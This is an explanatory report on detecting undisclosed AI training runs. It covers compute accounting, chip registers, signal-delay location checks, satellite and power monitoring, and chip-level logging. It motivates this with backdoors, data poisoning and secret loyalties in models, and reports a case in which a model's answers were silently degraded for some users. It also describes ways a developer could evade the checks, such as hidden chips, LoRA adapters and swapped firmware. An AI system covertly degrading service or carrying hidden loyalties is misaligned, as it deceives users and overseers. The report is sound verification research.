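# Compute accounting and hardware logging to detect undisclosed AI training runs

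## What an undisclosed training run is and how one could be ruled out

An AI developer can publish an account of how its model will behave, release the model, and later retrain it without telling anyone. Outsiders might detect this through hardware logging, in which the chips in a data center record what they run, or compute accounting. In compute accounting, an inspector compares the total computation those chips did with the amount the developer's declared work explains, and asks about the rest. Both methods are mostly proposals.

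The promise at stake is often a model spec, a document that sets out how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, finds that outside evidence of models following these documents is patchy, and adds that a developer is unlikely to disclose something objectionable in its spec, such as a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines this as a model having been intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a state, a company or a single executive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that current models can't scheme on a hidden actor's behalf, though later ones may be able to. Simple backdoors, where a trigger phrase sets off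 bad behavior, are already feasible. Training is the usual way to give a model a secret loyalty or a backdoor, so outsiders have reason to ask whether anyone has trained the model since its developer made the promise.

### What training does and what it costs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chips combine the input with the weights layer by layer to predict the next token. Serving a model to users requires only forward passes. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the prediction error, and then an update, which adjusts the weights accordingly.

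Pre-training starts from random weights and trains on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from an existing model, usually with far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely, so much of the compute goes to forward passes that generate text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and trains only those. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, allows runs in which only a named adapter may change and all other weights keep their starting values. An adapter can change a model's behavior substantially without altering the original weight file, so it has to count as part of the model's weights.

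The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual estimate of what a run costs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025) derives the 6 as follows. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips must compute how the error depends on the weights (to know how to change them) and also how it depends on the layer's inputs (to hand the error back to the layer before). That makes 4 more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the estimate in this form, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same 2 plus 4.

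OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for policing training through the chips, converts this into roughly 3,640 days of work for one Nvidia H100 at full speed, or about 87,000 chip-hours.

The formula holds for dense models, in which every weight is used for every token. Where only part of the network is active for a given token, N should count only that part, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, does in its table of training compute. The formula also leaves out attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones. Attention typically took less than 10% of the compute for the models in that table, but its share grows with the length of the input, so an inspector who applied the plain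 formula to training on very long documents would underestimate the compute an honest developer had used. By the same count, LoRA reduces compute by only about a third, from about 6 FLOP per weight and token to about 4, because the chips no longer need gradients for the frozen weights but still have to pass the error back through them. Most fine-tuning runs take little compute because D is small.

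### The prover, the verifier and the covert adversary

Large training runs need a cluster of hundreds or thousands of AI chips, connected by fast links and working together for weeks or months. A big model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. The prover is the party that runs the chips and must show that it kept the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The prover may be a company answering to a regulator or a state answering to a treaty partner. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all its companies, and the verifier is another such bloc that is willing to steal the prover's weights and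 code.

Because of that second suspicion, the prover cannot hand everything over, so nearly every proposal uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct other data with the same one. A developer can therefore give the verifier the hash of its training data today and keep the data private. If the verifier asks to check the data in a secure setting next year, only the original data will match the hash.

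A developer can hash a false record as easily as a true one, so a hash can show only that a record has not changed since it was hashed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for customers who fine-tune a provider's proprietary model, therefore separates two checks. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the stored records. To check whether the provider did the computation honestly, the customer has to arrange for selected forward passes, backward passes and weight updates to be repeated, then compare the results.

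How hard the verifier's job is depends on the kind of cheat it faces. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a covert adversary, which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. The idea comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* places this adversary between one that follows the protocol but snoops and one that will do anything. The paper defines a deterrence factor, ε, such that whenever a party cheats, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε. Some cheating may succeed, but the risk of detection is meant to deter it. According to Cankaya, this requires the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. If the probability of detection is 0.1, the loss must be more than ten times the expected gain.

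This greatly helps random inspection, since the verifier needs to catch only one instance. But the assumption may not fit every prover. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might not consider any available penalty ten times as large as the gain. Cankaya also worries about deniability. A hash may fail to match because of a flipped bit or a software fault, and if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, even a high detection rate won't deter anyone. Outright refusal to cooperate is easier to handle. Shavit would treat it as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

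### What counts as undisclosed

A training run is a computation that changes a model's weights, such as pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A declared run is one whose model, data, code and compute the developer has reported. An undisclosed run is one that the developer did not report, or that differed materially from its report.

The declaration in *OVIG* fixes the starting weights, the data, the training procedure, the number of steps, which weights may change, and the random choices and numerical settings a checker needs to repeat the run. A run that departs from any of these can differ materially from its declaration. Rounding differences between types of chip are not material, because two honest executions of the same task will produce slightly different numbers, and *OVIG* accepts both.

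If a developer trains on different data than it declared, the model, the number of steps and the compute may all still match its report, and only a check on the content of the run could expose the difference. Where the promise concerns a model's behavior, even a few hundred undeclared documents among billions are material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If the poisoned documents are in the declared data, however, the run is not undisclosed, even if the result is harmful. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher got malicious text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving it in public code repositories. An accurate declaration would have listed those repositories.

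A declared run that continues past its stated end is undisclosed from the first extra step. A verifier using Shavit's scheme could miss this extra training. The scheme sets a limit of H FLOP and looks for traces of a run that has passed it, but a trace from just beyond the limit is so unlikely to turn up that the scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Shavit accepts this gap, partly because a model improves only slowly with added compute, and partly because the verifier can halve H to compensate. Neither reason holds for a promise about a model's values. A short extra run at the end can change a model's conduct without making it more capable, and a promise of no further training already sets the limit at zero, so halving it doesn't help.

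A cloud customer's fine-tune can involve the model's developer, the owner of the chips, and the customer who brings the data. The run is undisclosed unless one of them reports it, even where no law requires a report. In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and very little fine-tuning comes near that. An undisclosed fine-tune does not break the developer's promise about its own model unless the developer then serves the altered version as the original. The compute accounts must still include the run because its chip-hours are part of the total. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations on their own chips, so that they would be blamed for failing to report them.

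Someone could also write new values into the weights directly, with no data and no backward pass. The definition covers this, since some computation changes the weights, but it takes so little compute that it would never show up in chip-hour records. To detect it, the verifier would have to compare the hash of the weights now in service with the hash of the weights that the last declared run produced.

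Other changes leave the weights alone and fall outside the definition. In July 2025 an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, led xAI's Grok to make antisemitic comments. Chan uses the episode to show what developers' safety frameworks fail to cover. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case from June 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its model Claude Fable that it would silently degrade the model's answers whenever a classifier detected that a user was developing frontier language models. The methods listed were changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state during a forward pass) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Only the fine-tuning involves a training run. Anthropic dropped the practice after a public outcry and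 now switches such users to another model openly. Forethought considers changes of this kind far easier to hide than a change of training target, which seems right. A developer could therefore pass a perfect inspection of its training and still break its commitments by making such changes.

### Five premises

The argument that no undisclosed run of any consequence has taken place rests on five premises:

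1. The verifier knows of all the relevant chips.
2. The records of what those chips did are genuine and complete.
3. The declared runs took place as the developer described them.
4. The declared work adds up to nearly all the work the chips did.
5. What is left over is too little to matter.

Every training run uses chips. If the verifier knows about all the chips and can trust their records, a secret run must either be covered by a false description of declared work or use compute that no declared work explains. Premise 3 rules out the false description, and premises 4 and 5 reduce the unexplained compute to less than a harmful run would need.

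Much of this structure is already in the literature. Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier must establish that the developer did what it reported and, separately, that what it reported was allowed. For undeclared uses, the verifier must establish that known data centers did no unreported work and that no hidden clusters exist. Shavit links known chips, accurate logs and authentic accounts of training in one chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the last step most clearly. A data center documents what its chips did, lets others verify the documents, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

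The five premises do not cover whether declared work was allowed. A developer could declare a fine-tuning run whose data teaches the model to favor the developer, and someone would have to read the data or test the model to detect that.

Every premise also has to hold. A prover that wants to cheat will pick the point where detection is least likely, so, as Baker and colleagues observe, a system is about as strong as its weakest part. It can be slightly weaker, because small violations in different places may add up. For instance, a prover could combine some compute from hidden chips with some from the unexplained part of a known cluster. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall threshold.

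Most of the proposals target very large runs, which affects premise 5 most. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In their example, a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data is within scope, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a developer could break it with very little compute. Shavit excludes small-scale training but acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model can do substantial harm. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and leave what comes after it to future agreements.

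A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days supplies 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared work accounts for 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 would cover about four-fifths of GPT-3's entire training if the chips ran at peak speed, which real runs never reach. At that speed, fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size on ten million tokens would take about three chip-hours.

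## Knowing where the chips are

Suppose a developer registers 10,000 chips, and an inspector confirms that declared work accounts for every chip-hour. The developer also keeps 200 chips in a building the inspector has never heard of. Nothing those 200 chips do will show up in the accounts, which cover only the chips on the list. Random inspections would miss them too, because the inspector draws the sample from the same list. The inspector therefore needs some reason beyond the developer's own records to believe that the list is complete.

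A verifier can search for hidden data centers or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart would do some of both but expect more from tracking chips, partly because hidden data centers may be hard to detect and partly because the chips pass through a narrow supply chain.

### A register from factory to destruction

Shavit would start tracking chips at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the sizes efficient training requires, and inspectors could count their output, for instance with cameras on the key machines. The plants produce wafers, discs that each carry many chips, and other companies cut these up and package them. Because there are more of these companies than plants, every handover would need secure transport and a record. If wafers or chips went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, a register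 would link its unique ID to that owner, and the entry would have to be updated whenever someone resold or damaged the chip. An owner who reported losing a large batch could expect an investigation.

Such a register would reveal any gap between the number of chips made and the number accounted for. For it to work, the countries that host the plants must cooperate, and other countries must be able to notice a new plant, perhaps by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits. The register would not cover chips sold before it began, so for those the verifier has to rely on owners' reports and on inspections to confirm them.

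Random checks of serial numbers keep the register accurate. The verifier picks chips from the register and asks to see them, and an inspector could examine their activity logs on the same visit. A matching serial number shows that the owner still has the chip and hasn't resold it. If 100 of 10,000 registered chips are missing, a check of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing that at least one is gone. If eight are missing, the chance is about 22%. Repeating the check monthly would raise that to about 95% within a year if the chips stayed missing. Monthly checks could easily miss chips that were gone only for a weekend, and they can't detect chips that were never registered.

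A developer can also use chips it doesn't own. A company can rent chips abroad without importing any, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes in describing the US Commerce Department's rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A list of the chips a developer owns would miss the rented ones, so the verifier also needs the cloud companies' records of their tenants.

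### Location by signal delay

A server at a known place can also check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply, but that can't make the chip seem closer than it is. Using several servers in different places narrows the area.

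This method can detect a registered chip that has left the country it was sold to. It needs a network connection and a key that nobody can extract, since Scher and Thiergart warn that whoever holds the key can fake the location. Chips that stop responding are also a problem, although many stopping at once would be a warning sign. The method gives only a general area, so it can't distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across town. That makes it more useful for export control than for checking a promise about retraining.

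Nvidia already offers something similar in software. According to TechInformed, which cites a Reuters report, the customer installs a program that estimates the chip's location from its telemetry and the time it takes to reach Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia offers attestation, a signed confirmation that the chip is genuine and its configuration has not been tampered with, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the H100, a Hopper chip, lacks that check.

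Until recently, the software was optional for most customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region had to enroll if they wanted official partner status, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November 2026 and will require all neoclouds (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia claims that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while xAI's Colossus site in Memphis alone has about 200,000. TecnoAndroid found no start date for the new requirement and no account of how auditors would verify locations.

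### Satellite images and power use

Satellite images don't depend on the owner's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests them on two sites.

The first is Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the construction firm Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center. An image from the day before supports that claim, showing a marked perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna stated that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. That image alone might not disprove the statement, but images from late May and June still show work at foundation level, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule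 also slipped. The first announcement promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025, while the April statement gave December 2026 for an "initial project phase".

In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but by April 2025 aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, which FAS calls a clear violation. Satellite images can also be clear enough to count turbines. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. By July it had received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

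In both cases the analyst knew where to look. FAS doubts that images can find even a very large data center without a known location, because the buildings may look too generic, and smaller ones can sit inside ordinary commercial premises. The images also can't show what is indoors. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment outside it. For Colossus, its estimate was 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300, which is accurate enough to confirm that a site is very large. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that infrared images may help, since chips give off heat that is hard to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes heat images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, but FAS leaves testing such images on data centers to future work.

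Electricity use gives a more direct measure. With a reasonably accurate reading of the energy reaching a site, a verifier can estimate how much computation the site can do and compare that with what the owner declared. The verifier needs meters on the grid or grid data, which a foreign verifier may have to get by espionage. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. At Colossus, 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead, so a 1% error in the site's reading could hide 2,000 chips.

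### Customs and sales records

Chip imports and sales both leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments look for imports well beyond what the declared data centers in a region need, and that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. The United States already runs similar checks on arms exports through its Blue Lantern program, before a license is granted, before shipment and after delivery. Customs data can reveal a large unexplained flow of chips into a country, but only if the paperwork is honest and normal demand is roughly known. They don't cover chips that never cross a border, though sales records cover some of these. In a market economy, a private company will struggle to hide a chip purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the purchase of a single server won't stand out among thousands of similar ones.

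### Chips outside any register in 2026

The factory-to-destruction register is still a proposal, and the stock of untracked chips keeps growing. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands sold by 2023. Many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and governments might be unable even to locate them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that hardware-based location checks can't be retrofitted to chips without suitable firmware, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. Shavit hopes that older chips will matter less as newer ones get faster. That seems right for frontier pre-training, but older chips are still good enough for fine-tuning.

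Smuggling estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation by American and Singaporean authorities for suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company has counted every chip in its deployments, so the $4.6 billion can't simply be added to a smuggling total. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A US senator's office, quoted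 in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites at least eight networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $25,000 per H100, the price Rahman uses, $100 million buys 4,000 chips, or fewer if it also has to cover servers.

All of these figures concern exports to China. They leave out chips that a developer bought legally at home and that no verifier has listed.

The Chip Security Act has much the same limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),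 the mechanism could be a location signal, but the draft also accepts facility inspections or company attestations. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, raises what seems a fair objection that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and that owners who know the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress has passed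 that package every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Even if the bill becomes law, the clause Rehman quotes would not put chips that an American developer keeps in the United States on any register.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from export violations. The Senate has passed it, but the House has not yet voted. Unlike most of the other methods, whistleblowing can reveal chips of any age and needs no new hardware.

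### Many small sites and a few chips

Critics object that a developer could spread a large training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. The usual reply is to register small clusters too. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory, which puts the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. The speed limit comes from a treaty that Scher and others proposed in 2025, and Rahman adds the memory limit because memory determines how large a model a site can hold. The US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set a much higher reporting threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Rahman estimates that adding the memory limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half and force the developer to run several times as many sites, with more staff who might report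 it. He doesn't claim that the lower threshold would make a scattered run impossible.

A small retraining run would stay below even this threshold. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and Rahman leaves such machines unregistered to spare ordinary research. A model the size of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the server could hold it. Even at a third of its peak speed, the server could train a LoRA adapter for the model on ten million tokens in about an hour. The eight chips cost about $200,000 and, at the Colossus rate, draw 12 kilowatts. Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of run his system can reliably detect, and a run like this one is far below that limit.

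The developer would also need a copy of the weights on those chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring a deployed model by using strong security to keep its weights inside one data center and watching that data center closely. The same measure would help here, because unregistered chips can't be used to retrain a model whose weights never reach them. A verifier worried about small runs would probably gain more from this than from extending the register down to single servers, although it would do nothing about a copy made before the monitoring began.

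## Chips that record what they run

An inspector who has a complete list of a developer's chips still has to find out what those chips did. Every step of a training run happens inside a chip, so records made there could in principle cover the whole run. However, the developer owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and would gain from a false record. Premise 2 holds only if the records stay genuine and complete under those conditions.

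### Random snapshots of the weights

One way to do this, which Shavit proposed in 2023, is for each chip to occasionally save the shard of the model it holds in memory during training. A shard is a list of millions or billions of weights. The chip updates it after every step, so the shard in memory is always the latest result of the run.

The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would do the saving. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of freezing the chip. The chip then sends a copy of its shard to the server's main processor, which puts it in the developer's own storage, and the firmware calculates the shard's hash. If the data center has no connection to the outside world, the firmware can keep the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its private key, send it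 to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgment before resuming work.

Later the verifier collects the hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce the matching shard and a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and intermediate weights needed to repeat parts of the run. Unrelated runs won't produce the same shard by chance, because even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values. If the developer can't explain a hash, the verifier has evidence of an undisclosed run.

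Shavit designed the scheme to catch very large runs, but the developer would also have to explain snapshots from small ones, since a shard by itself doesn't show how long the training lasted. A verifier checking a promise not to retrain could therefore use the scheme without changing it. Its weakness is that a fine-tuning run of a few chip-hours will usually end before any chip takes a snapshot.

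The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was coming could make sure that only harmless weights were in memory. Letting an outside server trigger the snapshots would allow fewer of them, but Shavit hesitates to do this because the signal would have to reach the firmware before the developer could react.

Each snapshot also slows training, because chips that train a model together wait for one another, so one frozen chip can hold up all the rest. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. In a run on 10,000 chips, that means 1,000 interruptions a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each lasted a second, the run would lose a little over 1% of its time. Shavit thinks developers would accept a total overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. At 100,000 chips, though, the interruptions would come every nine seconds, and the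 verifier would probably have to accept fewer snapshots per chip.

### Finding the weights in memory

While a chip trains a model, its memory holds the weights alongside batches of data and intermediate results. Different training programs put the weights in different places, and the firmware has no built-in way to locate them. Shavit suggests that the developer could state which region holds the weights. The firmware would then log that region together with a copy of the compiled code, the version of the program that the chip runs. The verifier could later compare the compiled code with the source code to work out whether the program kept its weights there. Because developers guard their source code, this check would have to happen somewhere secure.

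Shavit's more invasive alternative is to check the code before it runs. A server that the verifier trusts would confirm where the program stores its weights and then sign the program, and the firmware would refuse to run anything unsigned. Apple similarly restricts iPhones to approved apps. This would give the verifier much more certainty, but a developer would need a new signature whenever it changed its training code, which researchers do all the time.

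LoRA makes the search harder because it trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. A hash of those weights would still match the declared model, and the adapter takes up only a small part of the memory. A snapshot would reveal the run only if the firmware identified the adapter, or if the person who later read the logged code knew it was there.

A chip may have no weights to record, because AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models. Shavit sees no straightforward way for a chip to determine whether it is training a neural network. (Serving a model is easier to handle, since the firmware can take snapshots of those weights too.) Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt a fraction of the chips from logging, and would also like to exempt some for teaching and small-scale research. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the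 developer lets the verifier monitor, though Shavit hopes that verifiers could press developers to opt in more chips over time. A small exemption matters little for detecting very large runs, but exempting even 1% of a large cluster would leave far more chip-hours unlogged than a fine-tuning run needs.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit thinks that having chips report their logs remotely may be enough to deter most developers, but hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips in person. They would check serial numbers, read each chip's logged hashes, and look for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data center could remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site.

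The inspectors need to find only one chip that holds a snapshot from the undisclosed run. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants
- H is the size of the run in FLOP
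- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the developer owns
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718

To finish H FLOP in T days, the developer needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C gives the chance that a chip picked at random took part. If chips take snapshots at random times, at an average rate of f per day, the chance that a chip takes at least one in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two chances gives q, the probability that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that n inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)^n. The verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p, which requires n to be at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). Those n inspections can be spread over the whole run, so the formula's last factor, Tm/T, gives the share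 that falls in each monitoring period.

A run the size of GPT-3's needs 3,640 days of work from an H100 at full speed (H/a). If the developer owns 1,000 H100s and spreads the run over a year, it uses about ten of them, so a randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of having taken part. With f at 0.1 and monitoring periods of 30 days, f × Tm is 3, and a chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, which makes q about 0.95%. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 242 inspections over the year, or 20 in each period. Shavit's table gives 243 because it uses a slightly smaller H/a and rounds up. The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but its figures can be reproduced only with T at 365 days and Tm at 30.

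| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

With these settings, the number of inspections needed per year is roughly 2.4 times the number of such runs the developer could complete in a year using all its chips. The 1,000 chips could complete about 100 runs of GPT-3's size, which is why 242 inspections are needed. The smaller the share of a developer's computing capacity a run uses, the more inspections it takes to catch, however large the run is in absolute terms.

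The length of the run hardly affects the chance of detection. If the developer did the same run in 30 days on 121 chips, the verifier would need about 229 inspections a year. Shavit finds that even using fewer chips for a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more opportunities to find each chip. Spreading the run over more chips than necessary raises the chance. The formula assumes that the chips work at full speed, so a real run would occupy more chip-days and be easier to find.

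Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, particularly if a government forced them to. Shavit therefore treats the whole world as one developer. He imagines 10 million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take around 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which probably requires bringing the chips to a central site, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

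That comparison is encouraging for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP but not for much smaller ones. For 10²³ FLOP, the same calculation gives 23 million inspections a year and 23,000 inspectors, with each chip examined more than twice a year. The assumed total of 10 million chips is also out of date. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, and at that rate it would ship 10 million in under three years. Inspecting a single developer with a known cluster would be much more manageable.

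### Secure boot and attestation

The chip takes snapshots only if it runs the logging firmware, which secure boot is meant to guarantee. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's digital signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. The chipmaker usually signs the firmware, so if it signed only versions that take snapshots, an owner could not install one that doesn't. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

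Chipmakers have already signed firmware that doesn't log anything, so the chip would also have to reject older versions. A developer might also install the logging firmware only shortly before an inspection. Shavit proposes addressing this through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running and sends it to the verifier well before any inspection. The verifier compares the software's hashes with those of an approved version.

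An attestation doesn't prove much about what the chip ran at other times, so the verifier also needs evidence that the approved firmware was there all along. Baker and colleagues list several options. The chip could count the clock cycles it runs without approved firmware, using a counter that nobody can turn back. The verifier could send queries at random times and demand a quick answer, though a data center with no outside connection couldn't reply. Electricity meters could show that the chip had never been off. Many chips also let their owner switch off secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, but the companies that have tried this left flaws that others exploited.

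### Signed certificates of a workload

While a snapshot records one moment, a workload certificate is a chip's signed statement about a whole job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind, in which the chip signs only an amount of work. A meter in a protected area of the chip counts something such as clock cycles, which are relatively easy to count and roughly track the number of operations. The chip generates a private key, which never leaves it, and a public key, which the verifier receives in advance. The chip signs the meter's reading with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip. Adding other meters, such as one for data moving to and from memory, gives the verifier a way to notice if someone has interfered with one of them.

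Such a certificate would show that a chip had done 100 hours of work, but not whether the work was the declared run. Baker and colleagues outline a fuller version that ties a trained model to the code and data that produced it. When the developer loads a job onto the cluster, it states whether the job is training or serving and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data. Because the developer might lie, the system software analyzes the code and what happens in memory as the job runs. The software can run the checks immediately, or sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later in a secure setting. Checking that the developer hasn't mislabeled the weights is still an unsolved research problem, essentially the same one Shavit describes in finding the weights in memory.

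A developer could also fail to hand over a certificate. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count the certificates it has issued, using a counter that can only go up. If the count is 412 and the developer hands over 411, one is missing. The certificates could also record the chip-hours each job took, so that the developer could account for all its chips' time only by handing over every certificate. Or the chip could slow down unless it got regular confirmation that the verifier had received its certificates. This last idea resembles an existing commercial practice, since Intel already sells chips with features that work only after the customer buys a license.

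A cluster used for training might mix chips that issue certificates with others that don't. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check that the chips it works with follow the same rules, or that the main processor record the identity of every chip in the cluster and include these identities in the certificate.

### Confidential Computing

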